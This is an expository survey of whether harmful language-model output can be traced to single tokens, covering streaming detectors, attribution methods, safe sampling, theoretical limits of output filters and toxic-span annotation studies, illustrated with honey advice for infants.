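# Can harm in generated text be localized to individual tokens?

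## What it means to locate harm in a token

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, so a common word may be a single token while a rare drug name takes several. Developers have built many safety tools that also work on individual tokens, to keep models from producing insults, bomb recipes or bad medical advice. Some tools give every token a harm score, some cut an answer off at a particular token, and some train the model to make particular tokens less likely. All of these tools depend to some degree on the idea that harm has a position in a text. That idea is close to right for a slur shouted at someone, but an answer can contain no objectionable words and still give advice that could put a baby in hospital.

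### Token-by-token generation and the tools built on it

At each step the model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt P and an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole answer is therefore a product:

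p(t₁, …, tₙ | P) = p(t₁ | P) × p(t₂ | P, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | P, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each token's probability depends on the full prefix, which is the part of the answer written so far, so one early token can shift the probabilities of everything after it. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a story that opens with Billy waking up in a hotel or in a spaceship.

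Chat products usually show tokens as they arrive, which is a problem for a full-response detector, a classifier that judges an answer only once it is complete. The provider can hold the answer back until the check finishes, which makes users wait, or show it unchecked, in which case users may read the harmful part before it is caught (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026, *Predict, Don't React*). A streaming detector classifies the answer while it is still being written. Early attempts at this ran a full-response detector repeatedly on unfinished text. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that this wastes computation and requires a classifier trained only on whole answers to judge half-sentences.

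Tokens are a convenient unit for detecting harm because at every position the model computes activations, a long list of numbers that carry information about the text so far, which a small classifier can read with little compute. *PGuard* (2026) scores the text so far using the same computation that predicts the next token. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a separate guard model, one version of which classifies each token as it appears. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) mentions SentGuard, which instead buffers sentence-sized units and releases them once a classifier has cleared them. Other tools, called decoding filters, change the probabilities of the next token during generation to avoid harmful text.

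The term "token-level" can mislead, because most of these systems produce a score at each token but judge all the text so far. The *PGuard* score at position t is a probability given all the tokens from 1 to t. Li and colleagues describe their score as the current token's contribution to the harmfulness of the answer, but their formula also conditions on the prompt and every earlier token. A high score at the word "honey" therefore means that the text up to and including "honey" looks harmful. A list of banned words, by contrast, treats a word the same way wherever it appears.

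### Honey for a cough

Honey is a standard home remedy for a cough. The US CDC's *Manage Common Cold* recommends it for adults and children at least one year old, but warns against giving it to younger babies. The Government of Canada's *Infant botulism* explains that honey sometimes contains spores of the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum*, which can grow in an infant and produce toxins that may lead to paralysis. By the age of one, healthy children have gut bacteria that protect them.

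The illness is rare. Canada has recorded 42 cases since 1979, three of them linked to honey. The California Department of Public Health's *When to Avoid Honey* does not usually consider a single exposure risky, because many jars contain no spores. So "dangerous" here means a small chance of a very serious illness from a remedy the baby can easily do without.

Now take three sentences a chatbot might write:

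- "Give a six-year-old a spoonful of honey for the cough."
- "Give a six-month-old a spoonful of honey for the cough."
- "Never give a six-month-old a spoonful of honey for the cough."

The six-year-old's tip is ordinary advice and the six-month-old's is dangerous, though they differ only in "year" and "month", and nobody would call "month" a harmful word. The warning is not only safe but useful. Quebec's public health institute prints nearly the same thing in INSPQ's *Honey—never for babies under age 1*: "Never give honey to a child before the age of 1." Yet the warning contains every word of the dangerous tip. A filter that blocks any text containing a listed word therefore cannot stop the tip and let the warning through, whichever words its designers put on the list. (A filter that adds up scores has more room, since "never" could count in a text's favour.)

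The harm in this example is harder to locate if the parent has already given the child's age in the question. The answer can then be "A spoonful of honey before bed can ease the cough" for both children, so its text doesn't distinguish the safe case from the dangerous one. An exchange classifier at least receives the child's age, because it reads the answer together with the user's input.

### From lexical to compositional harm

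Some harms depend on more of the text and its context than others. Lexical harm is at one extreme, and a word or short phrase carries it in nearly any context. The usual example is a slur used as an insult. *MDIT-Bench* (2025), a test of toxicity in models that handle images as well as text, has a similar category, "explicit toxicity", for overt insults and discriminatory language. Compositional harm, such as that of the dangerous honey tip, is at the other extreme and arises only from the combination of several parts of the text, or of the text and its context.

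Few texts sit exactly at the lexical end of the scale. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) points out that the same short word is a slur in American usage and harmless in British English. Many texts fall in the middle. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxic French text, lists coded phrases that only an in-group recognises, hateful proposals in polite and reasonable-sounding language, and quotation of toxic speech with or without endorsement. A quotation contains the offensive words, but the harm still depends on what the writer does with them.

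Two definitions make the compositional end precise, and both come from outside plain text. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, study agents that operate a computer for a user. Writing I for the user's instruction and o₁ to oₙ for the screens the agent sees, they require

harm(I) = false, harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, and harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true.

In one task, an assistant has to book a spa session. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, another records that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and no page mentions a conflict. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026), on video moderation, likewise defines such harm so that every component must be harmless alone, but only some combination of two or more components must be harmful. The definition also depends on how the material is divided, for instance by time, by speaker, or into sound and picture.

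The harm in the dangerous honey tip is compositional if the answer is divided into words, but falls within one sentence if the answer is divided into sentences. When the child's age appears only in the question, even the whole answer is too small a unit to contain the harm. Whether harm can be localized therefore depends on the size of the unit, and a single token is nearly the smallest unit available.

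The missing part can also lie much further away than the previous message. *Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems* (2022) uses "conditionally unsafe" for text that endangers only some users, such as a suggestion to drink almond milk when the reader has a nut allergy. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) similarly defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. Working with real chat histories, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) note in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* that users often disclosed the relevant condition several turns or whole conversations earlier.

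Some harm also comes from what a text leaves out. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to review chatbot answers. An answer counted as unsafe if acting on any element of it could harm a patient. Their example, which resembles the honey case, is that salty broth recommended during an illness could harm a one-week-old. But the physicians could also fault an answer for omitting a fact or failing to ask a question. One of the patient questions, "How do I get rid of my child's phlegm cough?", gives no age. If the reply suggests honey without mentioning the age limit, the fault is the omission, so there is no token to score.

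"Harm" also covers several things, since a text can offend, give dangerous instructions, or leave the reader with a false belief. The Qwen Team's policy groups insults and hate speech, instructions for making weapons, and false information about public figures under one classifier, with a "controversial" label for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply. There is little reason to expect these harms to appear in text the same way. An insult can depend on one word, while instructions become useful only once enough of the steps are there. For false beliefs, the text alone may not be enough to identify the harm. "Honey is safe for babies" and "honey is safe for schoolchildren" are equally polite and fluent, and telling which is harmful requires knowing a fact about infant digestion.

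### Three questions about position

People who ask where the harm is in an answer may want to know which words make the text harmful, which words give a detector enough evidence to flag it, or at which word the model commits to a harmful answer. These can easily be different words.

Harm in a text can depend on several tokens together. In "Give a six-month-old a spoonful of honey for the cough", replacing "month" with "year" removes the danger, as does replacing the honey with saline nose drops or putting "never" at the front. The harm requires the age, the honey and the absence of a negation, and none of these is enough alone. Any method that must attribute the harm to a single token will therefore choose one more or less arbitrarily.

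Evidence of harm can appear before the harmful words. Kavumba and colleagues use the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must" as an example. It contains no instruction yet, so a detector of the onset, the first point at which the text so far counts as harmful, may still return "safe". Their own detector estimates a harm forecast, the probability that the finished answer will be harmful given the prompt and the prefix. The forecast should be high here if most of the likely continuations explain how to build the bomb. Evidence can also appear after the harmful words. In "Honey before bed works well, even at six months", the recommendation comes first, but a reader with no other information learns of the danger only at the last word.

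Whether a token commits the model to an outcome depends on the other answers the model could have given. Bigelow and colleagues measure this by resampling. At each position in a finished answer, they substitute other tokens the model was likely to choose, generate many continuations from each, and compare the outcomes. A forking token is one whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. In their illustration, writing 2021 or 2024 as the current year determines whether the model goes on to name Queen Elizabeth or King Charles as Britain's head of state.

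Suppose a parent asks about a six-month-old's cough, and nearly every continuation of "A" recommends a spoonful of honey, while nearly every continuation of "At" says "this age, avoid honey". The harmful advice is then very likely once the model generates "A", but no reader would mark that word as harmful, and no detector reading only the answer could act on it. The outcome may even be largely determined before any visible text. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, could predict refusal from the activations at the first token of a model's reasoning far better than from the token itself.

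Confusing the questions can lead a developer to label every token in an answer with the verdict on the whole answer. Kavumba and colleagues warn that this teaches a detector that "I", "The" and "This" are unsafe when they open a harmful answer.

### Five tests

Researchers have several ways of looking for the position of harm, and the tests do not all measure the same thing.

| Test | What it measures |
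|---|---|
| Asking people to mark spans (runs of consecutive words) | Which words readers point to as the harmful part |
| Deleting words | How far a harm judgement moves when a word is gone |
| Swapping words | Whether the judgement changes when one word or fact changes and the rest stays fixed |
| Finding the onset | How much of an answer has to be written before the text so far counts as harmful |
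| Reading model activations | How well a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, can predict harm or refusal at a given token |

Span marking comes from work on human-written text. Li and colleagues cite datasets of hate speech and toxic posts in which the marked spans can be as short as a single word or character. Span marking suits insults, but a reader of the honey tip could reasonably mark the honey, the age, both, or the whole sentence.

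Deletion has a different weakness because it can single out the word that makes a text safe. Removing "never" from the warning makes the text harmful, so "never" is the word that matters most to the warning's verdict. Deletion seems informative for the dangerous tip, where removing "six-month-old" mostly removes the danger.

Swaps give cleaner comparisons because the result is still a normal sentence. The Qwen Team pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that their classifier does not learn to associate "make" with harm. Zhou and colleagues change the hot tub's temperature from 40 °C to 32 °C and leave the rest of the task the same. The temperature swap shows that the harm depends on the temperature, but it does not locate the harm there, because the 40 °C booking would be fine for a client who was not pregnant.

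Annotators often mark the onset of harm only to the nearest sentence. Kavumba and colleagues count a detector as on time if it reacts by the end of the marked sentence, because such sentences tend to open with neutral words and the exact token where harm begins is undefined. A probe can read activations at every token, but the activations at "honey" can already encode the baby's age from earlier in the exchange, so a probe that succeeds at that word may be detecting the combination of honey and the baby's age.

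## What formal arguments show about token scores

Only two parts of the dangerous honey tip matter, the honey and the baby's age, so arithmetic is enough to check whether separate scores for its words can describe its harm.

### Words that are harmful only together

Let f be 1 if a text is harmful and 0 if it is not, and suppose that f depends only on which of two words the text contains ("six-month-old" counts as one word here). Where a word is absent, something harmless takes its place, such as saline drops for the honey or a six-year-old for the baby. The interaction between the two words is

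f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither).

The interaction between two words measures how much their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For "honey" and "six-month-old", only the combination is harmful, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

If each word had a fixed score and the harm of a text were the sum of its scores, the scores would cancel in this formula and every interaction would be zero. So no set of word scores adds up to the harm of the honey tip. A filter can still classify these examples correctly by flagging only totals above a threshold. If "honey" and "six-month-old" score 0.6 each, "never" scores −1 and the threshold is 1, the filter flags the dangerous tip and passes both the tip for the six-year-old and the warning.

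This stops working once "never" turns up in other advice. Consider four instructions about feeding a six-month-old:

- Give honey. (harmful)
- Never give honey. (safe)
- Give breast milk or formula. (safe)
- Never give breast milk or formula. (harmful)

The two harmful instructions together contain exactly the same words as the two safe ones, so both pairs have the same total score. Therefore, no choice of word scores can put both harmful instructions above the threshold and both safe ones at or below it. A filter that classifies all four correctly has to use combinations of words.

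### Splitting the blame between words

A common way to score a word is to delete it and measure how much the harm falls. Deleting "honey" from the dangerous tip reduces the harm from 1 to 0, so "honey" scores 1. "Six-month-old" scores 1 for the same reason, so the two scores add up to 2 even though the text's total harm is 1.

If a message contains two insults and either alone would make it harmful, deleting one leaves the message harmful. Each insult therefore scores zero, and the method finds no harmful words. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the same failure when two parts of a model do the same job. It adds that when the outcome is yes or no, deletion can only rate a part as critical or irrelevant.

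The interaction gives the exact size of both errors. If a text is harmless with both words removed, the two deletion scores add up to the total harm plus the interaction, which is 1 + 1 = 2 for the honey tip. For the two insults, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the deletion scores add up to 1 − 1 = 0. Scoring each word on its own produces the opposite error, with totals of 0 for the honey tip and 2 for the insults. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) illustrates the problem with a film review line, "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", where the importance of "not" depends on the words after it.

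The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players so that their shares add up to the total. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes it as adding the players one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the average change it makes. In the honey tip, the harm appears when the second word is added, and each word is equally likely to come second, so each gets ½.

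The two insults also get ½ each, because whichever comes first creates the harm. The two texts therefore get identical scores, even though a single deletion makes the first safe and leaves the second, with its two insults, just as harmful. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) explains that the Shapley value is characterised by how it distributes each joint effect among the members of the group that produces it. It splits the effect evenly, so the scores don't show whether the effect requires every member.

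The three key words in the warning "Never give a six-month-old honey" can come in six orders. "Never" removes the harm in the two orders where it comes last, so it scores −⅓. "Honey" creates the harm only in the order where it comes after "six-month-old" and before "never", so it scores ⅙. "Six-month-old" also scores ⅙. The scores correctly add up to zero, but a display that highlights every word with a positive score would mark "honey" and "six-month-old" as harmful in a useful warning.

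*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) turned the Shapley value into SHAP, a widely used method for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a limit on SHAP and any other method whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and which scores features separately when they do not interact. Without further assumptions, someone who sees only those scores can do no better than random guessing at how the output would respond to a change in one feature. The proof requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, and features that can take a range of values. It therefore doesn't directly cover a word that is either present or absent, although the honey tip and the two insults show the same failure in that case. Bilodeau and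 colleagues recommend deciding which change matters and then running the model on many changed inputs.

Another remedy is to score groups of words as well as single ones. *Faith-Shap* (2022) scores a film review whose writer was "completely blown away", and gives the pair "blown" and "away" 0.293, about twice the score of "blown" alone. Pair scores would also distinguish the honey tip from the two insults, because the interaction is positive in the tip and negative in the insults. But a 200-token answer has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples, and the honey warning needs a triple score.

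### The harm forecast and word order

Deletion treats a text as finished, but a language model writes it in order. Let Vₜ be the harm forecast after t tokens, so that V₀ is the forecast before the answer begins. Once the answer is complete, Vₙ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. A token's contribution is the change it makes to the forecast, Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁. When the contributions are added up, everything cancels except the two ends:

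(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀.

The contributions in a harmful answer therefore always add up to 1 − V₀. The differences between successive numbers in any sequence add up to the last number minus the first, so this total is not evidence that harm comes in token-sized pieces.

Suppose a model writes a cough tip for a leaflet. It recommends honey with probability 0.5 and saline drops otherwise. Independently, it addresses the tip to parents of a six-month-old with probability 0.2 and to parents of a six-year-old otherwise. Only honey for the six-month-old is harmful, so V₀ = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The model writes the harmful tip, either as "Honey helps a six-month-old's cough" or as "For a six-month-old's cough, try honey".

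| Word order | Forecast at each stage | Contribution of "honey" | Contribution of "six-month-old" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy first | 0.1 → 0.2 → 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Age first | 0.1 → 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average | | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Both sentences give the same advice, and the contributions add up to 0.9 in both, but the age gets most of the total in the first sentence and the honey gets the larger share in the second. SHAP similarly credits each feature with the change in the expected output when that feature becomes known. The order in which features become known affects their credit, so *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* averages over all orders.

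Even the average depends on the model's token probabilities. "Six-month-old" gets twice as much blame as "honey" because it was the less likely choice. If the model recommended honey 90% of the time, V₀ would be 0.18, and "honey" at the start of the sentence would contribute only 0.02.

The forecast before a token is the average of the forecasts after each possible next token, weighted by its probability. A token can therefore raise the forecast only if some alternative would have lowered it, and a token with probability 1 contributes nothing. If a model answers some prompt with a slur every time, V₀ is already 1 and the slur contributes zero. Contributions show where the outcome was still uncertain, which may be far from the words a reader would object to.

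Research on mathematical reasoning uses the same quantity with "correct" in place of "harmful". The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls tokens that sharply change the probability of a correct answer "pivotal tokens". In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated that probability by generating 64 continuations at each position they tested. This took 4,047 GPU-hours for seven models and 230 problems. In one solution, the probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither token was the one with the arithmetic mistake, and the probability recovered to 0.80 once the model wrote "But wait" and corrected itself.

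Some of the drops that Ko and colleagues found are doubtful, however. Depending on the model, between 9% and 48% of the tokens they flagged were ones the model had chosen with near certainty. By the averaging rule, a token with 99% probability cannot move the true forecast by more than 0.01, so many of those drops are probably noise from using only 64 continuations.

### Why a score at a token covers the whole prefix

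Streaming detectors and probes usually report a running score, which is closer to Vₜ than to a token's contribution. This is because, in transformers, the networks behind most current language models, each layer updates the activations at a position using information from that position and all earlier ones. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the activations at position t therefore depend only on tokens 1 to t. The same is true of any score that a probe computes from them. Subtracting each score from the next would give something like contributions, but those would change with word order, as they do in the cough tip.

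*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different inputs lead to different activations at the last token, even after training. The proof requires some conditions, all of which hold for GPT-2, an older language model, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. An age given in the parent's question must therefore leave some trace in the activations at "honey", but only experiments can show whether a small probe can extract it.

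### Sampling only the safe answers

The forecast also yields an exact rule for avoiding harm during generation. The goal is to remove the harmful answers from the model's range and keep the safe ones in their original proportions. By Bayes' rule, for a fixed prompt,

p(token | prefix, safe) = p(token | prefix) × P(safe | prefix, token) / P(safe | prefix).

"Safe" here means that the finished answer will be safe. The probability of that is one minus the forecast, so the rule multiplies each next-token probability by

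(1 − Vₜ) / (1 − Vₜ₋₁).

The rule lowers the probability of tokens that make harm more likely and gives probability zero to any token that makes harm certain. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) also writes the rule as a ratio of this kind. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) leaves out the denominator, which is the same for every candidate token, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

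If the cough tip names the remedy first, the multiplier for "honey" is 0.8 / 0.9, which lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.44. The probability of "saline drops" rises to 0.56. After "honey", the multiplier for "six-month-old" is zero, so the model always writes "six-year-old". The table compares this method with two simpler filters.

| Method | Honey, six-year-old | Saline, six-year-old | Saline, six-month-old | Honey, six-month-old |
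|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exact rule, either word order | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Ban on "honey" | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Block the completing word, remedy first | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Block the completing word, age first | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

The ban blocks both the dangerous tip and the ordinary advice for the six-year-old. Safe answers had a total probability of 0.9 before filtering, and the ban removes 0.4, or about 44% of that total.

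Blocking only the word that would complete the harmful combination keeps every safe answer possible but changes how often each one appears. If the remedy comes first, "honey" keeps its full probability of 0.5 despite its harmful continuation, and every answer that would have recommended honey for the baby recommends it for the six-year-old instead. If the age comes first, those answers recommend saline for the baby. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that filters which keep text within a grammar can distort the output in this way. According to the paper, exact filtering has to weight each candidate token by the probability that the text will eventually satisfy the constraint.

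The exact rule gives the same probabilities in either word order, even though the two words' contributions change. Safe sampling therefore does not require deciding which word makes the text harmful.

Even a ban on one word can distort the rest of the text. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, consider a rule against the token "bad". Removing "bad" from the options at every step guarantees that it never appears, but the resulting texts have different probabilities than if the model had generated freely and any text containing "bad" had been discarded. Yang and Klein call rules like this "prefix-checkable", meaning that a system can satisfy them just by never choosing a word that immediately breaks them. A ban on listed slurs is also prefix-checkable, but a ban on dangerous medical advice generally isn't.

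### The cost of an exact forecast

An exact forecast requires a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) shows that even the probability that a text will end in the word "love" requires such a sum. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that exact conditioning can be as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, even if the only condition is that the text has a given length. Conditions that depend only on a fixed number of opening tokens are easy by comparison. Kim and colleagues prove that, for some models and some easily checked rules, no efficient model that writes token by token can reproduce the filtered distribution exactly. Their proof assumes P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that, roughly, some problems are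 much harder to solve than to check. Both proofs use models designed to encode hard puzzles, so they show little about how hard it is to forecast an answer about coughs.

A simple method is to generate complete answers until one is safe, which Kim and colleagues note reproduces the filtered distribution exactly. It takes 1 / (1 − V₀) attempts on average, which is 1.1 for the cough tip but 100 if 99% of answers are harmful. It also needs a reliable judge of finished answers, and the user sees nothing until an answer passes. Much of the difficulty of exact filtering therefore comes from wanting to show text as the model writes it.

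*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful response instead of the full forecast. It searches the tree of possible answers and adds up the probabilities of branches that are already harmful. The search stops along a branch once it turns harmful, so the method assumes that later text cannot undo the harm. An answer that states a dangerous myth in its first sentence and refutes it in the second may violate that assumption. Other systems, including the detector by Kavumba and colleagues, learn to estimate the forecast from sampled continuations.

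*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) makes the sum feasible with two simplifications. It predicts continuations with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, and it computes the probability that a text is safe by multiplying one weight per token, each between 0 and 1. This product works for the two insults, because a weight of 0 on either makes the whole text unsafe, but it cannot represent the honey tip. For honey to be completely safe for a six-year-old, the weight of "honey" must be 1. For saline to be completely safe for a six-month-old, the weight of "six-month-old" must also be 1. Honey for a six-month-old then comes out as completely safe too.

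Weng and colleagues found that their token weights matched toxicity scores clearly less well than neural classifiers did. They take this as confirmation that toxicity cannot be fully broken down into token weights. The filter still reduced toxicity more than several systems with neural classifiers. Token weights may therefore be good enough for much offensive language, but this is weak evidence that they would work for medical advice.

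### What no output filter can guarantee

Every method so far assumes that someone can tell whether a finished answer is harmful. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) question this for semantic rules, such as a ban on instructions for illegal activities. They contrast these with syntactic rules, such as a ban on listed slurs, which software can enforce by looking for a pattern. For semantic rules, they rely on Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it behaves in a given way. A filter that judges code by what the code does will therefore get some cases wrong. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, whose outputs and memory are finite.

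Glukhov and colleagues' second argument does cover finite outputs. A text may have a hidden meaning for a reader who knows how to decode it, and a filter without that knowledge cannot rule this out. The argument assumes that the model can carry out any encoding the user requests, which they say may not hold for existing models. They add that a user could combine several individually acceptable answers into something harmful, in which case the harm is in a unit larger than any answer the filter checks. They conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and also use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

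*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, for a model that could produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine whether a text violates it. If the policy is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on all false statements of arithmetic is not, nor is a ban on all programs that would perform a harmful action.

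Compositional harm can be decidable. A short program could check whether a leaflet of simple tips mentions honey and an age under one without the word "never". Amer and colleagues note that even basic pattern rules can use some context, for instance by flagging a word unless a particular second word follows it. The honey example is therefore an argument against scoring words separately, while undecidability rules out a perfect filter of any design.

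The theorem also allows for good filters. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle but may be impractical to find. The theorem sets no minimum for the average error, since the infinitely many mistakes may all fall on texts that almost never occur. Amer and colleagues show that for any given pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted texts as rarely as one likes.

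*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines whether filters can be both efficient and accurate. It assumes that certain cryptographic tools exist, including puzzles that are quick to create and slow to solve. Under that assumption, for some models, no filter much faster than the model itself can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. In some cases, there is also no efficient filter that can tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model.

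Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but reply that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their result on output filters also depends on a standard of harm that the filter cannot access. They agree that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise from the text, as with most insults. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Their result on prompt filters concerns filters without full access to the model's architecture and weights, so it does not settle what a probe on the model's activations could achieve.

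A low average error rate is also less reassuring when some users are attackers. Suppose a fraction α of uses come from attackers, who get a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time they succeed. Amer and colleagues point out that the expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ, however rarely the filter fails on ordinary text. They recommend that a policy defined by meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate, and the pattern of use and kind of attacker for which that rate should hold.

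## What people mark when asked to find the harmful words

The honey tip shows that some harm cannot be divided among single words, but not how often this happens in real text. One way to find out is to ask people to mark the part responsible in texts that others have judged harmful. Researchers have done this mainly with insults and hate speech from social media, and people usually mark one or two words. This is good evidence that much online abuse lies in particular words, but weaker evidence about harmful text in general, because the datasets consist largely of posts that were selected with a word list or rated toxic by people who hadn't seen the surrounding conversation.

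### Marked spans in toxic comments

*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to find the toxic words in online comments. The organisers selected comments that most raters had judged toxic from Civil Comments, an archive of more than two million reader comments from online publications. "Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people want to leave a discussion. The organisers then asked new raters to highlight the toxic parts of 10,629 of these comments. Raters could highlight any number of spans, or tick a box to say that the comment wasn't toxic or that all of it should be marked. Each comment had between two and seven raters, and a character counted as toxic if a majority of them highlighted it.

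Most of the spans in the training data are single words, and the most frequent ones, such as "stupid" and "idiot", occur hundreds of times. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Salemi, Sabri and colleagues, 2021), a paper by one of the competing teams, reports an average of 2.29 words per span.

A simple list of words that appear often inside marked spans and rarely outside them did almost as well as the best machine-learning system. The list had an F1 score of 65, compared with 71 for the best system and 12 for random marking. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of highlighted characters that were correct with the share of toxic characters that the system found. One model that Salemi and colleagues built found 78% of the single-word spans but only 16% of the multi-word spans in full. These results are from 2021 models, but the word list's success mostly reflects what the raters marked.

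In *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), crowd-workers classified 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose "hateful" or "offensive" for a post, annotators then highlighted words or phrases that could justify the label. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post on average, while the average post in the whole dataset has 23.4. The three most common content words in the hateful spans are two slurs and "moslems", and they appear in 30% of all hateful posts. The top three for offensive posts appear in 47% of those posts.

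One of those three is "white", which, like "moslems", names a group of people and is not an insult by itself. The annotators seem to have marked the target of the abuse as well as the abuse, which makes sense if the two are harmful together. So a short span does not always mean that the words in it are harmful on their own.

The most recent large study of this kind is *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025). It merges five earlier datasets, including the two above, and students re-annotated 11,498 of the texts. Three students marked spans in the 5,506 texts judged toxic. They marked either individual words or the entire sentence, and chose the entire sentence in 33% of cases. That share is hard to reconcile with the reported span length, which averages 1.91 words with a maximum of 11, unless many of the texts are very short or the length figures leave out the whole-sentence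 spans. In the 2021 competition, a rater who thought the whole comment was toxic would have ticked a box and marked no span, so the same judgement can appear as a long span in one dataset and a missing span in another.

Words that annotators marked in one dataset are also a poor guide to those in another. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, built a word list from the *HateXplain* spans. It scored 65 on toxic posts from the same dataset but 14 on the competition's comments. A list built from the competition's spans scored 60 on the competition's comments but 25 on *HateXplain*. General-purpose lists of toxic words transferred better, with top scores of 46 and 47. So even where harm lies in particular words, which words carry it depends a good deal on the community and on what the researchers asked.

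### What an agreement of 0.55 means

Two raters who highlight almost nothing will agree about most of a comment, because most characters are unmarked by both. Cohen's kappa, the measure used in the competition, corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Suppose two raters each highlight 10 characters of a 100-character comment and have 6 of them in common. They agree on those 6 and on the 86 that neither highlighted, which is 92% of the comment. If each had highlighted 10 characters at random, they would still agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% on average. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

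The competition's organisers found something similar. Kappa averaged 0.61 on an initial 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 on samples of up to 1,000. These are averages over comments, so they could also come from a mixture of perfect matches and complete misses.

Much of the disagreement about which words are toxic comes from disagreement about whether the comment is toxic at all. In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022), which introduces the full ToxicSpans dataset behind the competition, five raters marked the same 87 comments. Agreement (kappa) was 0.65 on the 31 comments that all five considered toxic, 0.55 on the 51 that a majority considered toxic, and 0.48 on all 87.

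Other studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of annotators and can treat some disagreements as smaller than others. Atil and colleagues report an alpha of 0.55 for spans, using MASI to compare the sets of words that annotators marked. MASI is the number of words two annotators both marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked, multiplied by a weight. In its standard form, the weight is 1 if the sets are identical, ⅔ if one contains the other, ⅓ if they only partly overlap and 0 if they share no words.

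If one annotator marks "honey" in the dangerous tip and another marks both "honey" and "six-month-old", their similarity is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓. If one marks only "honey" and the other only "six-month-old", their similarity is zero, although both may understand why the tip is dangerous. Low agreement on spans can therefore be a sign of compositional harm, carelessness, or differing values.

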